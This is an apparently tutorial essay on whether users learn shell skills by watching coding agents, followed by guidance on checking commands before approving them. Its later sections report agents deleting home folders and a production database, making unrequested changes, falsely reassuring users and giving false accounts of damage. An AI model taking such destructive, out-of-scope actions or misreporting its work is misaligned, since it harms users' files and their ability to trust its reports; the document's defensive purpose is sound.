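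`|| true` makes a command count as successful even if it fails. It can be useful after a plain `lsof -i :3000`, because lsof returns an error when it finds nothing, so a free port could stop a longer series of commands. In the line above it adds nothing, because the shell normally takes the exit code from the last program in a pipe, which is `head`. For lsof on its own, the manual lists a narrower option, `-Q`, which makes an empty search count as a success. An older copy of lsof may lack this option, but `lsof -h` lists the ones it has.

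The habit does damage in a test script. If the second line of `check-retry.sh` ended in `|| true`, the script would always exit with code 0. `git bisect run` would then mark every commit it tested as good and report the newest commit in the range as the first bad one. Piping the test's output into `tail`, which keeps only the last lines, usually has the same effect, because the script then returns the exit code of `tail`.

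A command may also fail because the user types it on a different system. Agents often work in Linux, while the user's laptop may be a Mac. `sed -i 's/3/5/' config.txt` edits a file on Linux, but the macOS version of `sed` requires a filename ending for a backup copy after `-i`, and treats the editing instruction as that ending. The Mac form is `sed -i '' 's/3/5/' config.txt`. Arch Linux's copy of the lsof manual lists both systems as supported, so `lsof -i :3000` works on both, though the `-e` option works only on Linux. According to the jq manual, two of jq's date codes don't work on macOS. The manual installed on the user's machine is therefore a better guide than the session log.

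A command also isn't necessarily good technique just because the agent keeps using it. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes agents that overlook the cause of an error in a tool's output, choose a tool that uses more resources than necessary, or repeat a failed call without fixing what went wrong. The study covered 1,350 runs of SWE-agent, a research coding agent, on 90 bug-fixing tasks. In one run, the agent ran the same search three times in a row and moved on to running tests only after the researchers' software added a reminder.

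Other commands give the right answer and still teach a poor technique. Instead of jq, the agent in the session could have used `grep`, which searches text line by line:

```
grep -B 1 '"status": "failed"' results.json | grep '"name"'
```

The option `-B 1` also prints the line before each match, and the second `grep` keeps the lines that contain a name. On this file it finds `retries five times`, just as jq does. That may be good enough for an agent that has just read the file and will never run the command again. But a person who memorises it has learned a command that depends on the file's layout. If the next version of the test program writes each test's duration between its name and its status, the command prints nothing, even if tests have failed. It also prints nothing if the program leaves out the space after each colon, as many do to save room. UT Austin's slides describe `grep` on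 JSON as a sign of the wrong tool. The jq filter still works after both changes because it finds each field by name, wherever it is in the file.

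## Whether watching produces lasting skill

In the worked session, the user watched an agent run `lsof -nP -i :3000` to find which program was using port 3000. A month later, they may remember that some program can do this, even if they have forgotten its name (awareness). They may recognise the command when they see it again and be able to explain it (recognition). Or they may be able to type it at an empty prompt (unaided writing).

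Someone who works with an agent every day can do a lot just by being aware that a tool exists, because they can ask for it and let the agent write the command. When a permission prompt appears, they need to recognize what the command does. They need to write commands unaided when the agent is unavailable, or on a machine where they don't want it to run. One ability doesn't guarantee the next, since a person may recognize and explain `git bisect` but not know how to start one. The studies of tool discovery mostly examined awareness, while experiments on AI and skill have mostly tested whether people understand their work or can do it alone afterwards.

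### Performance during a task and learning that lasts

Working commands, sensible explanations and a passing test are weak evidence that someone has learned from an agent, though they can make the session feel like a good lesson. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) explain in *Learning versus performance* that people can observe only performance during training, and that performance is often an unreliable guide to whether understanding or skill has changed lastingly.

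Pan and Bjork (2020) describe two signs of lasting learning. Retention means keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months or years. Transfer means applying them in situations unlike the one where the person learned them. A user who still remembers `git log -S` months later has retained it. If they learned it by tracing a setting's history and later use it to find a deleted paragraph, they have also transferred it.

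According to Bjork (1999), some training conditions produce rapid improvement but poor retention, while others slow people down but help them remember, so learners can mistake rapid improvement for lasting learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) applies this to AI. Recalling something, checking it and correcting one's own errors feel like struggle, but they help build skill, so an assistant that takes over these steps also removes the practice they provide.

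Fan cites a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a GPT-4 chatbot raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam without it, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam.

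A coding agent widens the gap between performance and learning because it does most of the task. Passing tests are evidence that the agent could fix the fault, but not of what the user could do alone.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio with or without an AI assistant, 26 in each group. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once in the programming language Python. All the participants had used Python for more than a year and still wrote it at least weekly, but none had used Trio.

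Each person had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. The assistant was a chatbot beside the code editor that could see the participant's code and write a complete solution on request.

Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. People usually report this as AI users scoring "17% lower", meaning 17 percentage points. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738). If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.010).

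The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. AI did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The quiz covered debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions so that syntax errors wouldn't affect the scores. The result therefore mainly measures recognition and doesn't show whether people can write code unaided. It also can't measure awareness of Trio, because the instructions told everyone to use it.

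The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code, which is the closest of the three to recognising a command. Shen and Tamkin suggest that both groups read similar amounts of code during the tasks, but people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. They had not planned to break the results down by question type, so this is weaker evidence than the overall score. If the pattern holds, someone who reads an agent's commands may lose more debugging ability than reading ability.

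The researchers also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
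| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Half of these people scored about as well as the group without AI, or better, and took about as long. The other half scored far lower, and only those who delegated everything saved much time. The first and fourth rows are the most relevant to watching an agent. In both, the assistant wrote the code, but the people in the first row then asked about it, which is roughly what a user does when asking an agent to explain an unfamiliar command.

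But the 86% comes from two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have been the ones who asked questions. The table gives a reason to test whether asking for explanations protects learning, but doesn't establish that it does.

### Students who reviewed an agent's edits

Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which need less input from the user, but they did not test one. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and was limited to short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The study had no group without AI.

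The agent group produced more accurate websites in less time. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to look at it, apart from any pieces that a question displayed. The questions came in four types:

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and functions are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
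| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The widest gap is the least surprising, since people easily recognise code they have typed. Guessing would have given a score of 50% on those questions, so the agent group did little better than chance. The third question comes closest to testing whether people recognise what a command does, and the agent group scored 23 percentage points lower on it. The groups did equally well on the fourth. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how their website behaves even when they don't know the code.

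The interface showed students in the agent group each edit to accept or reject, along with a summary of what the agent had done. Of these experiments, this study is the closest to watching an agent's commands, and its result is discouraging. The seven students who accepted edits one file at a time at least once averaged 78% on the questions. The six who sometimes sent their next request without reviewing the last edits averaged 62%. The careful reviewers had also scored higher on an earlier web programming test, which may explain part of the difference. Even they scored below the chatbot group, which averaged about 84% across the four types of question.

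Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their websites, with only the chatbot to help. This was closer to writing code unaided, and most students had not expected it. The two groups did about equally well. A statistical analysis by Balepur and colleagues suggests that the agent group's better starting code offset its weaker understanding of that code. A user can therefore be well placed to continue a project despite having learned little from the session that produced it.

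### Later and longer tests

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles, for which prior knowledge matters less than in programming. Their 124 participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked without help at first, then spent 20 minutes in one of three groups, and then worked without help again. One group had no help during those 20 minutes. The other two could ask a simulated AI for the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

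Between the first and last stages, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order would be expected if easy help weakens learning, but the statistical evidence is weak. For the difference between cheap help and no help, Wu and colleagues report p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2, far above the usual limit of 0.05. In the last stage, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the no-help group.

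The number of requests people made was unrelated to how much they improved. People who spent a larger share of their time working before asking for help improved slightly more, but they chose how long to try, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement. As in writing commands unaided, people had to produce the answer alone, but the puzzles had no tools to discover or commands to recognise. The result slightly supports trying a problem before looking at the answer.

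All of these tests took place in the same session as the task, so they measure what people knew minutes later. Fan describes two trials outside programming that waited longer. In Barcaui (2025), 120 people studied with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In Contractor and Reyes (2026), access to an assistant raised the unaided scores of a group of 211 by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain was still there after a week. The gains were mainly among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant.

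Evidence over years is harder to interpret. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not observe who used AI, so he or she looked for habits that suggest it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, most users with more of these habits gained slightly less in their contest ratings. A typical difference in habits was associated with a reduction of about 6% of the average gain.

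However, among recent finalists in a major student contest that bans AI, a shift towards the same habits was associated with higher team scores. Yao suggests that people who use AI to support their practice get through the qualifying rounds, while those who use it to replace practice do not. This would fit both results, but other differences between elite competitors and everyone else might fit them too. Codeforces ratings are also an imperfect measure of unaided skill, because nobody supervises the site's contests.

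### When studying a solution teaches well

Research on worked examples gives strong reason to doubt that people learn only by doing the work themselves, though these results might suggest it. A worked example is a problem with its solution set out step by step. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), Sweller and Cooper had some students study solved equations, each followed by a similar one to solve, while others solved all the equations themselves. The students who studied examples spent less time learning and then solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors, but they had no such advantage on problems of a different kind.

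The usual explanation is that beginners who try to solve a problem use most of their attention searching for the next move and have little left for noticing why a move works. Reading a solution frees that attention by removing the search. Someone who has never heard of `lsof` could spend an hour trying to free a port and learn little except that restarting the computer helps. Such a user may learn more, in less time, from reading an agent's command than from trying alone.

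The benefit of watching depends on what the learner already knows. Kalyuga and colleagues, in *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples* (2001), found that examples lost their advantage as trainees gained experience, and solving problems eventually became the better way to learn. An experienced `git` user may therefore learn more about searching a project's history by writing the command first and then comparing it with the agent's.

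Lasting skill also depends on what the learner does with the example. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi and colleagues (1989) asked students to think aloud while they studied worked examples in physics. Those who later solved more problems had explained more of the steps to themselves, and had noticed more often when they didn't understand one. Good students may simply explain more, so Chi and colleagues tested whether asking students to explain helps them learn in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994). Fourteen eighth-grade students explained each line of a text about the circulation of the blood, and ten others read the text twice. Those who explained it improved more from a test before reading to one afterwards. The study was small, used a school text, and measured understanding, which is closer to recognizing a command than to writing one unaided.

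Explaining a step to oneself is different from reading someone else's explanation. A user who asks an agent what `-S` does gets a correct answer but may not go on to explain the step to themselves. The user in the worked session discovered their misunderstanding only because they had predicted the output first.

An agent's commands lack several features that make worked examples effective. They normally appear without the reasoning behind them, and in the order the task requires rather than the order a learner needs. After each command, the user sees the agent's next one instead of getting a similar problem to solve.

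### Confidence from watching

Watching can also make people think they have learned more than they have. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments with 2,225 people. In the first, 1,003 people who had not practised the trick rated their chances of pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes at the first attempt, from 1 (no chance) to 7 (certain success). Ratings averaged 3.12 among people who had watched a five-second video of the trick once and 3.91 among those who had watched it 20 times.

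In the next three experiments, the researchers compared people's predictions with what others could do after watching the same thing. The skills included throwing darts, doing the moonwalk and playing an online game. Repeated watching raised expectations but did not improve performance. A further experiment suggested that holding the equipment can reduce this overconfidence. People who watched someone juggle and then held the pins lowered their estimates of how much they had improved. Watching had taught them the steps but not how it feels to carry them out.

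The studies concern unaided performance, so they apply to writing shell commands. A user who has watched an agent use `jq` twenty times may feel sure they can write a filter, then discover at the prompt that they don't know where the brackets go. Trying to type one simple filter would correct that impression in a minute.

This comparison is limited because most of these skills were physical, while a shell command is text that a person can copy exactly. In the tablecloth experiment, people who saw written instructions for 60 seconds were barely more confident than people who saw them for five (3.14 against 3.01), a difference that could easily be chance. Reading commands in a session log may be closer to reading instructions than to watching a juggler. The students in the study by Balepur and colleagues also judged their own understanding fairly accurately. Those who said they understood their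 code tended to score higher on questions about it, and the agent group reported understanding less than the chatbot group did.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved. But almost half of the 18 people the researchers interviewed described only partial understanding or none. One said that following the agent as it worked made its actions easier to understand than seeing only the result. The researchers didn't test what these people knew, so the study can't show whether the confident ones were right.

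### An experiment on displayed commands

None of these studies tested whether people learn from the shell commands an agent displays. Nor have Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, yet run a user study of their system for adding short lessons to an agent's work. An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to four groups with the same tasks:

| Group | What people do | What the comparison would show |
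|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Work with an agent and see only its results | The starting point for the others |
| Visible | Also see every command and its output | Against "hidden": what people learn from seeing commands |
| Explained | Also say what each new command will do before it runs | Against "visible": what explaining adds |
| No agent | Do the tasks with manuals and a search engine | Against "visible": what people lose by handing over the work |

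The agent should replay a prepared session so that everyone in the first three groups sees the same dozen unfamiliar commands. A test beforehand would screen out people who already know them, and it should include other commands so that participants can't tell which ones are being studied. Participants should not expect a later test, because that would make them read more carefully than usual.

The main test should come a month after participants watch the agent. Taking a test strengthens memory, so only half of them should also take one on the day they watch. The test should begin with new problems and an empty prompt, to measure whether participants can write commands unaided and transfer what they learned. Those who can't write a command should then say whether they know of a tool for the job, which measures awareness. Participants should see and explain commands last, because seeing them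 earlier would give away answers to the other questions.

The experiment would need more people than the earlier ones. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found takes about 30 people per group. Merely displaying commands probably has a smaller effect. Detecting an effect of 0.4 would take 100 people per group, or 400 in all, plus replacements for those who don't return after a month. The researchers would also have to keep people from using AI during the tests. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and Shen and Tamkin later used screen recordings to check.

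If the "visible" group did better than the "hidden" group only at naming tools, watching an agent would help people discover tools but do little else. If the "visible" group also explained commands better, watching would help people understand what they approve. If the two groups did equally well on everything, people who want to learn from an agent's commands would have to set aside time to study them.

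## Judging what a command will do before approving it

A user may know what `rm -rf build/*` does in general and still not know which files it will delete. That depends on which folder the agent is in and what `build` contains, and how much the deletion matters depends on whether another copy exists. A permission prompt displays the text of a command, and the user has to work out its effect. Reviewers often miss dangerous commands, but a few checks before approval can catch many mistakes.

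### What goes wrong in practice

Zhong and colleagues collected their 290 reports of agents misusing files from public posts between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, led by Claude Code with 97 and Codex with 61. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

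Of the 290 reports, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated how an attack could work, and 83 described a flaw without demonstrating harm. Among the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, agents overwrote files in 44%, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. A user who watches only for `rm` would miss the overwrites, the largest group, although many of them came from the agents' editing tools and not from shell commands.

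In 42% of the reports, the harm reached files outside the project, such as personal documents or system settings. Git can't restore these because it keeps a history only of files committed to the project. Among the reports with a known outcome, 40% of the losses were permanent, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo.

These percentages describe the reports, not how often agents cause harm. People are more likely to post about a wiped disk than about a lost line of text, and hardly anyone reports a session in which nothing went wrong. The demonstrated attacks probably also raise the share of reports that involve leaks.

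User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the actions ran without a prompt, typically because the user had chosen bypass mode. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide soundly. One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in `setup.py`.

### Deleting a file named ~

Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder instead. Docker, a company that sells sandboxes for coding agents, describes a similar report from November 2025. Claude Code had created a folder named `~` by mistake, and later tried to remove it:

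```
rm -rf ~
```

The shell replaces an unquoted `~` with the path of the user's home folder before it starts `rm`. `rm` therefore received a path such as `/home/anna` and deleted everything in it. Quotation marks would have prevented this, because the shell leaves a quoted tilde alone, according to *SC2088*, a page in the documentation for the script checker ShellCheck. The command `rm -rf '~'` deletes only the stray folder. The mistake is easy to miss because the unquoted command seems to match the agent's intention.

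The same character caused another loss in December 2025. A user asked Claude Code to clean up an old project, and it ran this command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three paths are folders in the project, and the fourth is the home folder. The user lost documents, photos and saved passwords. Willison (2025) quotes the reply in which Claude identified the problem after examining the log. The user was in bypass mode, so no prompt appeared, but a prompt might not have helped. Walker, a developer who commented on the case, thought the first half of the command looked fine, and a person would have had to read to the last path to see the danger.

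### Agreeing to terraform destroy

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev approved a command he knew well, and it deleted his company's database. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses, and he managed the site's servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services. Terraform lists what it manages in a state file, and `terraform destroy` removes everything on that list.

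Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing services and began creating them again. He stopped it and asked Claude Code to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and told the agent about it. He didn't notice the agent unpack the folder and replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the real site.

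The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, saying it would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a copy he couldn't see and restored the database after 24 hours.

Grigorev teaches Terraform, but he hadn't known about the change of state file, as he explained in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He was also in bypass mode, so he agreed to the agent's proposal without answering a formal permission prompt. A prompt containing only `terraform destroy` would have given him no new information. The same command would have removed the duplicates half an hour earlier, but it removed the whole site after the files changed.

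Zhong and colleagues also list cases in which users did answer a prompt. One Claude Code user approved `rm -rf` several times without reading the prompts and lost configuration files. Another user chose "allow always" while Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, was installing packages. The agent then deleted the contents of the user's home folder.

### Which program runs?

The word at the start of a line may not be the name of the program that does the damage. Consider this command:

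```
cd build && find . -name '*.log' | xargs rm
```

A reader can split the line at `&&`, `||`, `;` and `|`, ignoring any inside quotation marks, and look at each piece. Here `cd` changes to the `build` folder, and `&&` runs the rest only if that succeeds. `find` lists the files whose names end in `.log`. `xargs` passes those names to `rm`, which deletes the files.

Agents often surround one important step with several harmless ones. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace a word in a file, the approval prompt contained a check that the file existed, an error message, the replacement itself and a search to confirm the result. Only the replacement, `sed -i`, changed anything. The longest Codex command in their tests was 330 characters. One of the reports describes a Codex prompt that displayed only the first of several chained commands, so it is worth expanding a prompt that looks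 cut off.

If every part of the command only reads data, and none of that data is secret, the user can usually approve it at this point. The remaining questions mainly apply to commands that write, delete, install, run other code or use the network.

### Which files will it affect?

The shell fills in wildcards, tildes and variables before the program starts. A variable is a name that stands for a stored value, and begins with a dollar sign when a command uses it:

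```
rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*
```

If `BUILD_DIR` holds `/home/anna/app/build`, this command empties the build folder. If the variable is empty, the path becomes `/*`, which matches every folder at the top level of the disk. `rm` then deletes whatever the user's account has permission to delete. The CyberSec Guru, a security website, describes an agent that made a similar mistake while trying to empty some cache folders. A quoting error left a variable blank, which widened the deletion to the whole system.

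Putting `echo` in front displays the line with its values filled in:

```
echo rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*
```

The agent should run the `echo` check, because a variable in the agent's shell may not exist in the user's own terminal. `echo` prevents only the command directly after it from running. If the line continues with `&&` or a pipe, the next program still runs, and a `>` still overwrites its file. Writing `"${BUILD_DIR:?}"` in the real command makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty.

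Spaces in file names can cause trouble too. In the `find` example above, `xargs` treats a space as the end of a name. If the folder contains `old data.log`, `rm` looks for `./old` and `data.log`, and may delete a different file from the one `find` listed.

The current folder matters as much as the names. In another of the 290 reports, a user interrupted Claude Code, which then lost track of its shell's current folder and ran `rm -rf *` in the project's main folder instead of the build folder inside it. The command looks the same in either folder, but `pwd` prints the current one. A full path in the command, such as `/home/anna/app/build`, shows where it will act.

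### Does it start code that the prompt does not show?

Some commands only start other code. `python3 setup.py` runs a file in the project, `npm test` runs whatever command the project has stored under that name, and `make` follows instructions in a file called a Makefile. The user has to open those files to find out what will happen. With `setup.py`, this takes one command:

```
cat setup.py
```

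The lines to look for in a short script are those that delete or overwrite files, contact the network, or use paths outside the project. If the script runs another script, the user has to read that one too. If the user has already read and committed a script, `git diff HEAD -- setup.py` shows only the changes since the last commit.

An agent may also write the script itself, and the prompt to run it may contain only its file name. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds that September. The French programming site Developpez.com, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé...*, attributes the deletion to a cleanup script the agent had written, which failed to recognise certain links on Windows. A link is an entry in one folder that leads to a file or folder elsewhere, so a script that follows it can delete files far from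 where it started. The agent's script destroyed the project's working folder and damaged its Git history.

A user can't always judge a command by reading it. For example, `cargo build` may run build scripts from hundreds of packages, and nobody can read them all before each build. For commands like this, the user has to trust where the packages come from or run the build in a sandbox that blocks access to private files and the network.

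### Does it send anything out?

`curl` often downloads things, but it can also upload them:

```
curl -F 'file=@debug.log' https://paste.example.com
```

The option `-F` sends data as a web form would, and the `@` makes `curl` attach the contents of `debug.log`. The user needs to know what is in the file and who can read it once it is uploaded. A log may contain passwords or customers' names. `git push` and `npm publish` also send data to a server, and may make it public.

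A command can leak a secret even if it contains no obvious networking program. The harness sends the command's output to the model, which usually runs on another company's computers. Many projects keep passwords and API keys (codes that let a program use an online service) in a file called `.env`, and `cat .env` prints that file, so the harness sends them to the model too. In one report, Claude Code displayed three such files and exposed at least eight keys and passwords.

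There is often a way to get the answer without printing the secret. If the agent only needs to know whether the project has an API key, it can count the matching lines:

```
grep -c '^API_KEY=' .env
```

This prints `1` if the file has one such line, and doesn't print the key.

### Can it be undone?

A command is easier to approve if the user knows how to reverse it. This one is hard to reverse:

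```
git restore .
```

The command replaces the project's files in the current folder with the last versions saved in Git. Any edits since then are lost because Git has no copy of them. One user lost hours of work when Codex ran it. `git diff` shows the edits that would be lost. `git stash` also returns the project to its last commit, but saves the edits so that `git stash pop` can restore them.

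Deleting files from the shell is usually harder to undo than deleting them with a mouse, because `rm` doesn't move them to the Trash. Docker describes a case in which Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, deleted at least 15,000 family photos through the terminal. The owner got them back only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

A backup helps only if the command can't reach it. Grigorev expected to restore his database from its nightly backups, but Amazon's system had deleted them along with the database. He now keeps a separate copy that Terraform doesn't manage. A backup also doesn't help with a leaked password, which the user has to replace.

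### Does it fit the task?

A command can be clear and still have nothing to do with the user's request. One user asked Copilot to move a file, and it proposed deleting the entire folder. The user stopped the deletion at the permission prompt, because they could see the mismatch without knowing much about the shell.

Smaller mismatches take more care to notice. Another user asked Claude Code to remove a folder only if it was empty. The agent used `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder even if it contains files, and this folder held files that had no other copy. `rmdir` would have matched the request, because it removes only empty folders.

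Agents often go beyond their tasks, as *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found in simulated work. On file-management tasks, they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. On system tasks, they made unrequested changes to the working environment in up to 53%, for example by running `git checkout` or installing packages. These are the highest rates in the results, so typical rates are lower. Some extra steps are sensible, such as installing packages that tests need. But a user who can't say how a command helps with the task should ask about it before approving it.

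### A worked example with git clean

Suppose a project won't build, and the agent suspects leftover files. It asks to run:

```
git clean -fdx
```

The command runs `git`, its purpose fits the task, and it names no files. According to Git's manual, `git clean` removes files that are not under version control, starting from the current folder. By default, it won't delete anything without `-f`, so `-f` appears in most real uses and isn't a warning sign in itself. Adding `-d` makes it remove untracked folders too.

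The dangerous option in `git clean` is `-x`. Projects usually have a list of files for Git to ignore. `git clean` normally leaves these files alone, but with `-x` it deletes them too. According to the manual, this is useful for removing build products, which is probably why the agent included it. But people also have Git ignore local settings and passwords to keep them out of the shared history, so Git has no copy to restore.

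Replacing `f` with `n` gives a preview, which lists the files without deleting them:

```
git clean -ndx
```

In this invented project, it prints:

```
Would remove .env
Would remove dist/
Would remove node_modules/
Would remove notes.txt
```

The agent can recreate `dist`, which contains the built application, and `node_modules`, which contains downloaded packages. The user would permanently lose `.env`, which holds their local settings and keys, and `notes.txt`, a file they wrote yesterday and never added to Git.

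The user should refuse, and ask the agent to clean only the folder that matters:

```
git clean -fdx dist/
```

The preview must keep all the other option letters from the real command. Without the `x`, `git clean -nd` would list only `notes.txt`, and the user would approve the real command without knowing that it also deletes `.env`. Even the correct preview shows `dist/` as a single line, however many files it contains, so a user who isn't sure what the folder holds should list its contents first.

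In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, Gemini CLI ran `git clean` and `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted edits. The user lost eleven and a half hours of work.

### Previews for other commands

Many programs have an option to show what they would do without doing it. `rm` doesn't, but a user can pass the same paths to `ls` first to see what they match.

| Command | Preview | What the preview leaves out |
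|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf build/*` | `ls -d build/*` | The contents of any folders it lists |
| `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete` | `find . -name '*.tmp' -print` | What is in the files |
| `sed -i 's/3/5/' config.txt` | `sed 's/3/5/' config.txt` | Which lines differ, since it prints the whole file |
| `rsync -a --delete photos/ backup/` | `rsync -anv --delete photos/ backup/` | What has changed inside each file |
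| `make clean` | `make -n clean` | The effect of the commands it prints |
| `git push` | `git push --dry-run` | The contents of the commits |
| `terraform destroy` | `terraform plan -destroy` | Any change to the state file after the preview |

`rsync` copies one folder to another, and with `--delete` it also removes anything from the copy that is missing from the original. If someone swaps the two folders by accident, a preview with `--dry-run -v` will list the files that would be deleted.

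A preview is reliable only if it runs in the same folder as the real command, with the same options and variables, and shortly before it. In Grigorev's case, a preview run before the agent unpacked the old files would have listed only the duplicates, while one run just before the deletion would have listed the real database. Some previews also execute part of what they show. For instance, `make -n` still runs any lines that the Makefile marks to run even in a preview, so it isn't a safe way to inspect a stranger's project.

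### Checking the agent's own description

Reading the agent's description of a command is quicker than working through the command itself, and it helps show what the agent intends. But the same model writes both, so a mistake about the command's effect will probably appear in both. An agent could honestly describe `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's home directory, as removing a stray folder.

For the same reason, an agent's reassurance is weak evidence that a command is safe. In one report, Claude Code told a user its operations were safe while running `git reset --hard` and `git checkout`, which destroyed hours of work. Agents often don't notice the damage afterwards. Among the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

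Zhong and colleagues also tested whether agents recognise hidden damage. They built 11 projects in which an ordinary command, such as one to check the code's style or install a package, also deleted or overwrote files. Each project had at most 41 lines of code, so the agents could easily have inspected most of them first. Claude Code and Copilot each triggered the damage in ten of the 11 tasks, and Gemini CLI in nine. Codex asked the user every time, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command. When it asked, Codex described the command as necessary for the task and didn't mention the damage.

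In another version of the test, the researchers gave Claude Code a list of changed files after each command. It recognised and reversed the damage in eight tasks but still accepted it in three. In one of those three, an installer had overwritten the project's settings and its `.env` file, and the agent concluded that this was normal. These agents used models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a model can't know that a settings file was the user's only copy unless something in the project or the conversation reveals it.

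Users can get more from an agent by asking for evidence instead of an opinion. For example, asking it to "list every file this would delete, without deleting anything" makes it run a preview, whose output comes from the program itself, whereas asking "Is this safe?" invites reassurance. The user should read the preview's output and not just the agent's summary, which may leave out an important line.

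The user can also compare the agent's description with the command itself. If the description lists three old folders to delete but the command contains four paths, the user has a reason to refuse before working out what the fourth one is.

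## Why people approve without reading, and what they miss

Users approve almost every permission prompt they see. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Giri and Raina found that users approved 97.1% in one week of sessions with Kiro's terminal version. Most of Kiro's tool calls ran without a prompt, so its users stopped only about one call in 220. All three figures come from posts that promote automatic review. Both companies link the high rates to approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar prompts.

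### Approval rates and catch rates

Careful users would also approve nearly everything, because most commands are safe. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse that one and approve 99.9% of the prompts, while someone who never reads them would approve 100%.

Real users also refuse some safe commands, perhaps because they want the work done differently. If *p* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate (the share of dangerous commands that the reviewer refuses) and *f* the share of safe commands that the reviewer refuses, then:

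approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*

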